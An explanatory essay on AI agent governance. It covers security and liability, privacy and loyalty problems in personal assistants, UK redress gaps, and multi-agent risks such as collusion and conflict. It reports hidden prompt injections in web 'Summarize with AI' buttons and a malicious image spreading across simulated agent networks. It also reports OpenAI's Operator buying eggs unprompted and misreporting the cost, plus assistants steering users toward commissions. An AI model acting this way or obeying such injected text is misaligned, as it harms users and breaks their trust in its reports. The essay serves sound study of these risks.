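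It is difficult to decide how much access an agent can lose before it stops being worth having. A purchasing agent in a perfect sandbox, for example, cannot buy anything. The directorate says organisations should use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, but it says in the same document that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. Many organisations have evidently decided that the benefits justify more risk than the directorate would accept. Determining whether they are wrong requires a judgement about what the agent is for, which the security category does not provide.

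### Societal integration

Societal integration covers the longer-term work of fitting agents into the law, the economy and politics. The guide's examples include liability rules, fair access to agents, agents that follow the law, and commitment devices, which make an agent's promises binding. This category is the broadest of the five, and its contents have the least in common.

A commitment device could be as simple as a deposit. For example, a supplier's agent promises to deliver paper by Friday and leaves £500 with a neutral third party. The third party pays the buyer if the paper doesn't arrive, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the agent. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, think such devices will be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, so work on them could wait. Fair access is about unequal bargaining. If a landlord's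 expensive agent negotiates the rent with a tenant's free one, the tenant may lose money on every renewal even if neither agent breaks a rule.

Liability is the most urgent of these in practice, since agents already cause losses. In the United States, it has become central to the federal government's approach to AI safety. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules. In October, a new federal task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. But few precedents show who has to pay when an agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be.

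According to Otsuka and colleagues, no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents as of April 2026. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems by risk but does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) distinguishes holding people responsible for an agent from holding the agent itself liable. Holding people responsible only requires knowing which person or company is behind the agent, however many copies are running. Holding the agent liable is much more demanding, because the law would need to single out something with stable and coherent goals. Otherwise the penalty would not give anything a reason to behave better. The argument for trying is that in some cases no human is in a good position to prevent the harm. For a business with a purchasing agent, agent liability is still a remote concern, and it would do better to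 find out whether its insurance covers the agent's mistakes.

### What sorting by outcome leaves out

Several measures would fit in more than one category. Sandboxing protects an agent from attackers, but it also limits what a badly behaved agent can do, which is the definition of control. Rollback repairs damage from attacks as well as accidents, and the Australian Signals Directorate discusses it under resilience. Agent identifiers make agents visible, but they are also a security measure, because the directorate wants organisations to refuse access to any agent whose identity is not on a trusted list. Identifiers can also help a court assign liability, which requires knowing whose agent was involved.

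Some overlap is harmless in a field guide, because a newcomer only needs to find each measure once. A category such as control is also useful because it prompts readers to ask what would stop an agent from doing something if it tried. The categories should age fairly well because they describe aims, whereas a guide organised around the agents of April 2025 would already look dated.

The larger weakness is that naming an outcome does not show who is responsible for it. A minister, a bank and a software company could each read the chapter on control and conclude that it was meant for someone else. The directorate's guidance avoids this by stating at the start of each set of practices whether it is mainly for developers, vendors or operators, so readers find out sooner what to do.

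The categories also don't show how many others have to adopt a measure for it to work. Chan and colleagues point out that an identifier is useful only if other parties recognise it, while rollback and human oversight help straight away, even if few organisations adopt them. The table applies this distinction to five measures from the guide.

| Measure | Category | Who has to act | Use to a single adopter |
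|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Visibility | Agent builders, and the services that check it | Low until other services recognise it |
| Activity log | Visibility | Developers and deployers | High, if someone keeps and reads it |
| Rollback | Control | Deployers, and often banks or suppliers | High for its own files, lower for payments |
| Sandboxing | Security and robustness | Developers and deployers | High |
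| Liability rules | Societal integration | Legislatures and courts | None, since a company cannot adopt them alone |

Sorting by outcome groups activity logs with identifiers as visibility measures, but in ease of adoption, logs are closer to sandboxing than to identifiers. A business could start keeping better logs today, but an identifier that every bank accepts might take years to negotiate. Banks would also have to pay for much of the work, although customers would get a lot of the benefit.

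The guide's scheme also obscures the order in which measures have to happen. *Always-On Agents* argues that a system cannot undo an action it did not record, so a company that buys a rollback system before it has decent logs has probably wasted its money. The guide puts logging and rollback in separate categories, which makes it easy to fund one without the other.

### Whether the field is neglected

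The guide says that the study of agent governance is in its infancy and that only a few researchers were working on it, mainly in civil society organisations, public research institutes and leading AI companies. This supports its call for more investment. Its claim about the number of researchers was plausible in April 2025 but is hard to check, because people who work on agents often also work on other things and have job titles that don't mention agents.

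A rough headcount of the wider field gives it some support. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, 500 of them in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Only a fraction of them could have worked on agent governance. The author guessed the number for each organisation after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader noticed that estimates for past years had always been revised upward, and suggested that the true figure might be 50% to 100% higher. The published tables also leave out IAPS itself. But even twice the estimate, about 2,200 people, would be a small number for the whole of AI safety.

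AI companies may not make up the difference. In a March opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The comparison may be partly rhetorical, and what counts as a safety job is debatable, but the estimate is consistent with the other one.

Governments have given agents much more attention since the guide came out. The law firm Pillsbury reports that early in 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public for information on securing agents and announced listening sessions, alongside its initiative on agent standards. By May, six national cybersecurity agencies had written joint guidance. The claim that few people work on agent governance is therefore weaker now, at least for security.

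The attention is uneven, though. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources for a report on agent identity alone, and they describe a growing market of companies selling identity products. But rollback of actions in the outside world remains rare, and there was no dedicated, secure system for reporting agent incidents when *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in August 2025. A funder who took the guide's claim at face value could easily pay for another paper on agent identity instead of work on these gaps.

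Chan and colleagues offer a better starting point for a funder with little money, although they do not rank the measures. They suggest that organisations with few resources could concentrate on measures that do not depend on wide adoption. Rollback and human oversight fit this description, because a small team can build and test them by itself. Governments have more reason to work on identifiers and liability, because a single organisation can do little there until someone gets banks, software companies and courts to agree.

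## The Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute on people's rights

A shopping agent that keeps perfect logs, resists every attacker and stops when told to could still leave its user worse off, for example by passing her medical history to an insurer or choosing the shop that pays its provider a commission. Two organisations took up problems like these in 2025. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is an American nonprofit that has campaigned for civil liberties online since 1994. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British institute that studies how data and AI affect society.

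CDT writes about agents, while Ada writes about "Advanced AI Assistants". Smakman (2025), in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms*, describes these as highly personalised systems that converse fluently and take on roles people would otherwise fill, such as lawyer, therapist or companion. These assistants can act for their users but don't have to, so some of Ada's work concerns chatbots that only talk.

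### CDT's six questions

CDT's AI Governance Lab published a brief called *AI Agents in Focus* in May 2025. CDT had noticed that people often lacked the precise language to define an agent, let alone debate policy. According to CDT's newsletter that month, *What Can AI Do For You?* (2025), the brief covers the kinds of products companies were building, how agents work, and six policy considerations: security, privacy, control, human-likeness, governance infrastructure and the allocation of responsibility.

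A month earlier, Joshi (2025) had asked developers questions about the same six topics in *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers*. Joshi, a fellow at the Lab, uses "agent" for systems that plan and carry out tasks on behalf of users with increasing autonomy. Most of the questions are about whether these systems really act on behalf of users.

The discussion of security, which includes prompt injection, overlaps with the IAPS guide. Joshi's example for control is a user who asked OpenAI's Operator to find a nearby shop with the cheapest eggs. Operator bought a dozen for a total of $31 without asking, then misreported the cost. OpenAI had assured users that Operator would ask for confirmation. Joshi wants to know how developers decide which actions need approval and how reliably the software enforces that decision.

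On infrastructure, Joshi says it may be hard to enforce agent identifiers without weakening privacy, anonymity or free expression, a difficulty the other guides mostly don't emphasize. An identifier that helps the police trace a scam could also let a website see who sent an agent to read about abortion law.

Most developers disclaim liability by supplying their agents "as is". Joshi points out that some also call an agent a "research preview" while including it in an expensive subscription. The company can then describe any failure as part of an experiment, even though customers have paid for the agent. The EU had recently dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let consumers sue over harm caused by the fault of an AI developer, provider or user.

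Joshi asks developers to answer the six questions publicly, support their safety claims with evidence, and stop releasing powerful agents as prototypes. The requests to lawmakers are vaguer. In an undated interview, Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology*, Joshi says that outside researchers work in an "information vacuum" and that policy made without more transparency could be speculative or misdirected. That is a sensible reason to start with disclosure, but the questions set no standard for a good answer, so a company could answer all six without changing anything else it does.

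CDT is more definite about privacy law. In the same month as the agents brief, it backed state bills based on data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs for a given purpose. It also joined more than 140 organisations in opposing a proposal in Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them with comparable federal protections.

### What an assistant has to know

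MacCarthy (2025) points out in *The Privacy Challenges of Emerging Personalized AI Services* that a chatbot needs a detailed profile of its user to give good answers, and an agent needs an even more detailed one to carry out tasks. Suppose a nurse in Leeds has car insurance that will renew at £520, and she gives an assistant access to her email, calendar and bank account to find something cheaper. The assistant has a good use for all three, because the renewal notice is in her email, her calendar shows how often she drives to work, and her bank balance shows whether she can pay for the whole year up front.

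The same access also covers much that is unrelated to cars. Joshi warns that a scheduling agent connected to someone's email, calendar and messages could infer their medical conditions or financial activity. A free morning every other Tuesday, a payment to a clinic and a reminder not to eat breakfast may be enough for it to infer an illness that no single message mentions.

*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a CDT brief on personalised AI, explains how these details reach the language model. The software around the model adds information to the nurse's request before passing it on, usually without changing the model itself. This includes her earlier messages from the same conversation, along with facts and summaries saved from previous ones. The software can also search her documents for passages close in meaning to the request, even if they share no words with it. Some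 systems use a second model to condense her past behaviour into a long string of numbers that helps predict what she wants.

The privacy problems depend on the method. If the assistant has saved a note that the nurse has a daughter, she can read and delete it, but she can't read the string of numbers, and it can be hard to tell which of her characteristics it captures. Searching by meaning can also retrieve the wrong information. Suppose an insurer's form asks about medical conditions, and the assistant finds an old letter about tests for epilepsy but misses the later one that ruled it out. It then reports that she has epilepsy, and her quotes go up without her ever learning why.

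Sampson and Bogen recommend controls that limit the use of information to a particular purpose. For example, someone may tell a chatbot about an illness to ask about symptoms, without wanting it to affect the adverts they see or the answers to unrelated questions. Such controls are harder to build for an assistant than for an ordinary database, where a diagnosis has its own labelled field and a simple rule can block access to it. In an inbox, the diagnosis might appear in an email about lunch, so the developer first has to build something that recognises it.

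Data minimisation has a similar problem. The principle works well for a torch app, which plainly doesn't need a contact list. But an assistant that helps with whatever comes up has a plausible use for almost everything, so a minimisation rule would do little unless it applied to each task separately. For the insurance job, the assistant needs one email, an estimate of mileage and a few facts about the driver, not ten years of correspondence.

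The best case against strict limits is that personalisation gives people more choice. In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) argues that policymakers should strengthen transparency, accountability and user control without constraining the technology's development. This argument has considerable merit. The nurse's bank and email provider already hold her data, and she connected them because she did not want to spend an evening comparing policies. Some developers process personal data on the user's device. Telling an assistant to forget something is also easier than searching through menus.

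But the controls help only if they work, and Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, found in July 2025 that settings for deleting an assistant's memories could behave unpredictably, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Sampson and Bogen also doubt that people can make informed choices about their data across dozens or hundreds of services. Connecting the accounts also creates a risk that no setting removes, because someone who breaks into the assistant can reach all three.

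### Who the assistant serves

Suppose the assistant fills in the form correctly and finds two policies with identical cover, one for £410 and one for £450. The insurer charging £450 pays the assistant's provider £30 per sale, and the assistant buys that policy. The nurse is pleased to have saved £70 on her renewal price. But she is £40 worse off than she should be, even though there was no attack or malfunction.

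Sampson and Bogen expected companies to explore arrangements like this, such as kickbacks for purchases on particular websites, payments from brands that want to be recommended more often, and product placement in generated images. By August 2026, Meta, Google and OpenAI were exploring ways to put advertising in their chatbots, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). Charging the nurse a subscription might not remove the incentive to gather her data, because a company that wants her to renew every month still benefits from knowing a lot about her.

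Access to her bank account makes this worse. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a travel agent program that compares prices with what it has learned about how much its user is willing to pay. This information helps the program find a trip she can afford, but it would be just as useful to an airline deciding how much to charge her.

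In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay, Bogen argues that ordinary commercial incentives are enough to harm people this way, even if the model does what its makers want and nobody at the company is malicious. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* also treats the issue as separate from alignment. The IAPS guide defined alignment in terms of an agent's principal, and the nurse would naturally assume she is the principal. If the principal is really the provider, an assistant that earns the provider £30 is well aligned by that definition.

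The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, draws on the law on human representatives such as lawyers and estate agents. Stanford HAI proposes a duty of loyalty. Roughly, the provider would have to put the nurse's interests ahead of its own when the assistant acts for her, much as a lawyer may not take a fee from the other side to steer a client into a bad settlement.

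The provider has a fairly good defence, which is that commissions pay for services people would otherwise not get. Price comparison websites work this way, and many of their users save money. The nurse might otherwise have let her old policy renew at £520, in which case even the biased assistant saved her £70. A strict ban on commissions could limit honest assistants to people who can pay for them.

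This is a good argument for allowing commissions, but not for hiding them. The usual compromise is to require disclosure, which works less well for agents than for websites. The nurse delegated the job to avoid looking at a page of quotes, so she is unlikely to read a notice at the bottom of one. A rule about which policy the assistant can choose would protect her better. For instance, the provider could keep its commissions as long as the assistant never bought a policy when an equivalent one was cheaper.

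Even that rule would not stop outsiders from interfering with the assistant. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers found that companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages, telling the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. The Columbia Journalism Review reports more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. An insurer could use the same method to save itself the £30.

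### Depending on the assistant

By the third year, the nurse no longer checks what the assistant buys. She has forgotten what car insurance ought to cost, and a rival assistant would have to learn about her from scratch. Smakman reports that assistants encourage this reliance because they seem human and are endlessly supportive. As trust grows, people may examine recommendations less critically, and the assistant comes to control which information and products they see.

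The reliance can also be emotional. Joshi notes that tens of millions of people use AI companions every day, often for more than an hour, and cites a study by OpenAI and MIT in which longer chatbot use went along with worse well-being among lonelier users. This is a correlation, and people may talk to chatbots more when they already feel bad. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* says that some heavy users of personalised chatbots have reported growing loneliness and dependency over longer periods. That is a little more worrying, although it also doesn't show which caused which.

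The evidence on whether developers should make assistants less human is mixed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) compared users in several countries and found that a design choice with one effect in Brazil could have the opposite effect in Japan. The paper rejects the view that human-like design is inherently risky and argues against a single rule for everyone. Joshi acknowledges that people find human-like systems more useful and that colleagues disagree about how to approach the issue.

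CDT has since moved to a narrower and probably more useful focus. Its *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) classifies deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. A regulator could more easily forbid a chatbot from pleading with someone who is trying to end the conversation than decide how warm the chatbot's tone should be.

Practical dependence is not always bad, either. Few people can do their own conveyancing, and a nurse who works nights may be glad never to think about car insurance again. Dependence becomes a problem if she can't leave when the service gets worse. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK regulators for competition, finance, data protection and communications. The concerns firms raised with it included heavy reliance on a few model providers, and they called for interoperability, meaning that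 products from different companies should work together. If the nurse could move her assistant's memory of her to a competitor, as she can move her phone number, her provider would have more reason to find the £410 policy.

### Consent that outlasts the task

In January, the nurse approved three requests for access. In March, the assistant noticed that she had two breakdown policies and cancelled one. In June, it moved money between accounts to pay a bill and left her overdrawn. In September, it read an email from her sister about a divorce and moved a family lunch. The nurse never objected to any of this, but she was thinking about car insurance when she approved the requests, and her sister was never asked for permission.

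This can happen because permission to read an inbox generally covers the whole inbox for as long as the connection lasts. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a brief from another Washington think tank, describes a "persistent agent profile", which keeps an identity linked to the user from one session to the next. With such a profile, the nurse doesn't have to introduce herself every time, but a decision she made in January still applies in September.

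Participants in the DRCF's sessions on agentic AI discussed two remedies. One is to end an assistant's authority when its task ends, so an assistant looking for a mortgage would lose its permission once the user had secured one. The other is to ask for consent again, prominently, while the assistant is working. In the nurse's case, the first remedy would have disconnected her bank account on the day the new policy began and prevented the June overdraft.

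Both remedies make the assistant less convenient. The nurse would have to reconnect everything next January, and until then the assistant would not spot the duplicate breakdown policy, which she might well have wanted it to cancel. Frequent requests also become less effective, because people who see twenty a day tend to approve the next one without reading it.

People often give broad consent in advance. They set up direct debits and give relatives power of attorney, and an employer doesn't approve each email an assistant sends. With a direct debit, a company can change the amount it collects each month just by notifying the customer. People accept this partly because their bank must refund them if the company makes a mistake. The same could apply to agents. Standing permission is reasonable for moving a lunch, which the nurse can easily move back, but an agent should ask again before it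 cancels insurance or sends medical details to a stranger.

### Ada's test of UK law

If the nurse discovers the £40, she might want it back. The Ada Lovelace Institute looked into whether people in her position would have any remedy. Its project page, *How can (A)I help?*, lists the planned methods as a literature review, legal analysis, public participation research and expert interviews. One paper, *Delegation Nation*, introduces the assistants and why they matter. Another, *The Regulation of Delegation*, draws on an analysis by the law firm AWO of what the law in England and Wales would do in four invented cases:

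- A mental well-being assistant seems caring but fails to notice that a user is getting worse, and does not direct them to professional help.
- A personal assistant manages someone's purchases and investments but makes decisions that are not in their best financial interests.
- A legal advice assistant, linked to a legal centre, gives wrong advice to someone drafting a response in a housing or benefits claim.
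- A companion gradually reinforces one ideology in conversation, and the user's political views become more intolerant.

Smakman, who works on law and policy at the institute, reports that it was hard to find an effective route to redress in any of the cases. Only the second case clearly involves an agent that acts on the world, but it is close to the nurse's situation, and the reasons Smakman gives for this difficulty apply quite well to the nurse.

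First, the UK has no law specifically about AI, so she would have to rely on a patchwork of data protection, consumer and financial rules. Some of the stronger protections also apply only above a threshold. For example, a well-being assistant counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a company can probably avoid the stricter rules by marketing the same software as emotional support.

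Next, she would need evidence. Data protection law entitles her to general information about how the company processes her data, but not to an explanation of why the assistant chose the £450 policy. In many kinds of claim, she would also have to show that the developer fell below the required standard of care, which is poorly defined for systems this new.

The nurse's trust in the assistant could count against her because, as Smakman points out, people may be legally expected to have used their chances to limit a loss, and she stopped checking two years ago. The company that encouraged her to rely on its assistant might argue that she relied on it too much. Finally, some questions don't fit obviously into existing law, such as the legal status of an assistant's "decision". The user in the fourth case would find it even harder to get redress, since the law offers no clear remedy for a change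 in someone's opinions.

Ada has stated its conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025) quotes it as saying that the law provides "no meaningful protection". *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes a passage with the phrase "insufficient protection". The weaker version is easier to defend, because Smakman allows that some existing rules may cover part of the problem. Like other legal analyses based on invented cases, the study assumes harm and examines how the law would respond, so it can't show how often assistants cause harm. A judge may also read the law more generously than AWO did. With so few real cases to study, though, it is hard to see a better method.

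The study set out to test the UK government's apparent view that existing regulation already covers AI. Regulators have been active since then. A 2026 summary by the law firm Ashurst lists a forthcoming statutory code on AI and automated decision-making from the data protection regulator, which could carry weight as evidence in enforcement. A good code could resolve much of the uncertainty about the standard of care, at least for personal data. The financial regulator is running live tests of AI and reviewing how advanced models could change retail finance by 2030. Firms also told the DRCF that regulators should look at what a system does and how autonomous it is, rather than simply label it "agentic" or "not agentic". That approach might help with thresholds that depend on marketing. It would do little for the user whose politics changed, because it isn't clear which regulator would handle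 the complaint.

The most serious objection to Ada's approach is that it leaves out what people would have without the assistant. Bad advice about housing benefit harms a claimant, but the alternative may have been a three-month wait for an adviser or no advice at all. UK regulators also see benefits. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, which summarises their joint paper, describes the main opportunity for individuals as a "delegation layer" between people and the digital services they use. This saves the nurse an evening, and it might help someone who can't follow an official form in English get a benefit they would otherwise never have claimed.

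Sampson and Bogen accept that personalised assistants could be especially valuable to people who have trouble getting support elsewhere, but they worry about what else the assistants might do with users' information. An assistant that simplifies its explanations for a user with limited English might also recommend a narrower range of jobs. A disabled person who asks for plain language could get suggestions based on a false assumption about their abilities. Making the assistant less adaptable would remove the benefit along with the harm. It would be better to let the assistant consider a user's limited English when explaining things but not when giving careers advice, though developers find this sort of purpose limit difficult to build.

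Wider access also makes the gaps in the law more important. People with no other source of advice are less likely to notice when an assistant gets something wrong. And someone who could not afford a solicitor to challenge a benefits decision probably cannot afford one to sue over the bad advice.

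## The Cooperative AI Foundation's report on risks from interacting agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, covers multi-agent risk, meaning harm that arises from agents interacting, even if each one works as intended. It was published in February 2025 by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems. Suppose the nurse can't decide where to eat on Saturday, so her assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in Leeds and plans to cancel all but one. This suits her well, but if thousands of assistants do it, the restaurants look full all week and most people find it harder to get a table than before. The report gives a similar example.

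The report has 44 authors. Most work at universities, but seven list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, so AI companies were better represented than at CSET's workshop. According to a note, being an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Alan Chan, who led the part on governance, and Iason Gabriel, who advised on several parts and co-wrote the CSET report, were both mentioned earlier. Where these overviews of the field agree, it is partly because some of the same people worked on them.

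### Why testing one agent at a time is not enough

Developers usually test an agent by itself. According to Hammond and colleagues, passing such a test doesn't show that the agent will be safe around other agents. Two agents can each be perfectly aligned with their own users and still clash, because the users want different things. An error rate acceptable in one agent may become unacceptable when a dozen agents pass work along a chain. Groups of agents can also do things that no member can do alone. The report cites a study in which splitting a harmful task between two AI models worked far better than giving it to either one, although each had seemed safe enough separately.

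The report leaves out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single agent, including the problem of aligning an agent with its own user. It also says that it neglects almost all the benefits of agents working together, so a government can't use it to judge whether a market full of agents would be worth having.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents' goals agree and whether cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Collusion is undesirable cooperation, such as sellers fixing a price.

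Conflict is the easiest to show with numbers. Suppose two assistants are booking tables for two users, A and B, in a town with few restaurants. Each assistant can hold one table or several. The invented scores below rate the outcome for each user from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B's assistant holds one table | B's assistant holds several |
|---|---|---|
| **A's assistant holds one table** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
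| **A's assistant holds several** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B's assistant does, A's assistant does better by holding several tables, getting 4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B's assistant. Two loyal assistants therefore end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Making each assistant more loyal to its own user wouldn't help, because that loyalty is why they both hold several tables.

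The report's definition of conflict is broader than the everyday one in some ways and narrower in others. It covers any outcome that could be improved for one party without making another worse off, so it includes overfishing as well as war. The result of 2 each qualifies. But if A's assistant grabs several tables while B's holds only one, that isn't a conflict by this definition, because any change would leave A worse off, though B would probably call it one. The report covers this sort of exploitation elsewhere, under inequality between people with strong and weak agents.

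The same table can also describe collusion. Suppose A and B are petrol stations, and "holds one table" becomes "keeps the price high". The stations still prefer 3 each to 2 each, but their customers pay the higher price and would much rather the stations failed to cooperate. Whether cooperation is a good thing can't be judged from the agents' scores alone, because it also depends on how others are affected.

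The report's best evidence of collusion in practice also comes from petrol stations. German stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins at the stations that adopted them rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude.

On conflict, the report cites a benchmark called GovSim, in which 15 language models managed a shared fishery, a common pasture and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. In another study, five models each played the leaders of eight imaginary countries, and all five escalated in some way.

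The report includes its own experiment on miscoordination. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A second model described a road scene to both, and each chose a move. The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. This clearly shows that two competent drivers can follow incompatible conventions. It is much weaker evidence of how often real cars would do so, since drivers in the same country usually learn the same rule, and the simulated drivers had no chance to signal.

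The report predicts that miscoordination will become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating. It raises more concern about conflict and collusion, which could get worse as agents become more capable of pursuing goals that set them against each other or against the public.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also sort risks by their causes, whereas the IAPS guide sorts measures by what they achieve. They describe seven risk factors but warn that these overlap and that the list may be incomplete.

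Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't. Suppose a seller's agent will accept £800 for a used car and a buyer's agent will pay up to £900. Both have a reason to hide their limits. If the seller's agent holds out for £950 and the buyer's for £750, they miss a deal that would have pleased both users. Cleverer agents may not solve this, because they would still have an incentive to bluff.

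Network effects depend on how agents are connected. To illustrate them, the researchers took 100 BuzzFeed news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite the articles in different styles. Other copies of GPT-3.5 answered about 96% of the questions correctly when given the original articles, but below 60% when given the eighth rewrite. The test counts a missing fact the same as a false one, and an article rewritten for teenagers may reasonably drop some details. Still, the changes from one version to the next might have seemed minor to an editor comparing the two.

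Selection pressures work over a longer period. People keep the agents that serve them well and drop the others, so a trait such as aggression can spread without anyone choosing it. In one study, agents played a repeated social dilemma, and later generations could inherit the highest-earning strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups were often below 60%.

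Destabilising dynamics appear when agents keep reacting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million. In the stock market's flash crash of May 2010, about $1 trillion of value disappeared in 15 minutes, as trading rose to almost eight times its level at the same time the previous day. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The algorithms also acted too fast for people to step in.

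Commitment and trust are a problem because an agent that someone can create and delete in seconds has little reputation to lose. One solution is to let agents bind themselves to their promises, as with the deposit in the IAPS guide's category of societal integration. However, agents could also use this ability to commit to threats. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were killed or incapacitated. The difficulty of stopping it made it a convincing deterrent, but also meant that a mistake could have been catastrophic.

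Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite plans. The report gives a hypothetical example of moderation bots on a social network that gradually shift users' politics, although each bot only filters unwanted posts or tries to keep people engaged. This is the only factor for which the report offers no case study, and it describes the discussion as speculative.

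Multi-agent security concerns attacks that use many agents or spread between them. In one cited study, a single malicious image could spread through agents' ordinary exchanges and compromise a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, it would reach a million in about 20 steps, so an operator who waited for the first few complaints would be late to respond.

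### How well the claims hold up

The report's real-world evidence, such as petrol prices and the flash crash, involves programs much simpler than today's agents. Its experiments with language models are more relevant, but they are small and use old models, probably because some of them came out of a hackathon in 2023. An experiment like the one with the ambulance can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it will be among deployed agents, which may be able to talk to each other, have different instructions or work under a person's supervision. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the report, *New Report*, acknowledges that most of these dynamics "have not yet emerged".

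Experiments from 2026 use newer models and sometimes much larger groups. The evidence on miscoordination is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language model agents play the cooking game Overcooked as well with unfamiliar partners as with familiar ones, whereas agents specially trained for the game do much worse with strangers. This is encouraging, but most language model agents barely score in Hanabi, a card game in which players have to work out their own cards from other people's hints.

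Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test, *GT-HarmBench*, partly funded by the Cooperative AI Foundation. They turned entries from a database of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister has to decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. Each of the 15 models played both sides, and on average they reached the outcome with the greatest total benefit 61% of the time.

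In the scenarios built like the restaurant table, that figure averaged 47%, ranging from 98% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Both models faced the same incentives, so conflict depends a lot on which model people choose as well as on the situation. A model's general capability had no clear link to how well the two sides did together. This weakens both the worry that more capable agents will naturally fight more and the hope that they will naturally coordinate. In games where both sides gain most by taking a risk together, GPT-5.2 scored only 31%, while the much older GPT-4o scored 72%.

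The wording of the scenario also affects what models choose. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemmas and left only the scores, the models ended up at the selfish outcome about 91% of the time. Similarly, every model in *CoopEval* (2026) defected throughout in unmodified social dilemmas. An agent's behaviour in a bare game is therefore a poor guide to how it would advise a defence minister, and the reverse is probably true. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) sensibly argues for testing agents in many environments before drawing conclusions about how they make decisions.

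Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies by telling six models that a particular arrangement was in place. The most effective was a trusted mediator that privately recommends a move to each side, which raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points from 62%. Binding contracts added only three points overall, and they made outcomes worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. Crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts, and to 26% when the players could exchange messages first. The contracts were only described in a prompt, but this result supports the report's warning that the power to commit can backfire.

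The evidence on selection pressures has improved the most. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for several games, with instructions either to be selfish or to serve the group. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more.

In one of the games, each player either keeps a point or contributes it. The contributions double, and everyone gets an equal share. In a group of four, each player gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 point if nobody does, but a lone free-rider gets 2.5. A contributor gets back half of their own point in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64.

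After 2,000 generations of copying, 40% of the users in groups of four still had agents with cooperative instructions, compared with 11% in groups of 64. On a scale from the worst possible total earnings to the best, the small groups reached 65% and the large ones 4%. Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survives in small groups because some groups happen to contain only cooperators, who do well enough that others copy them.

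Real users would behave differently, since some are loyal to a brand or can't be bothered to switch. The simulated agents also couldn't communicate or recognise each other. Willis and colleagues, who include Joel Leibo, a co-author of the foundation's report, say their results indicate risks and don't predict what will happen. Even so, thousands of anonymous assistants competing for the same restaurant tables would be quite similar to the simulated groups of 64.

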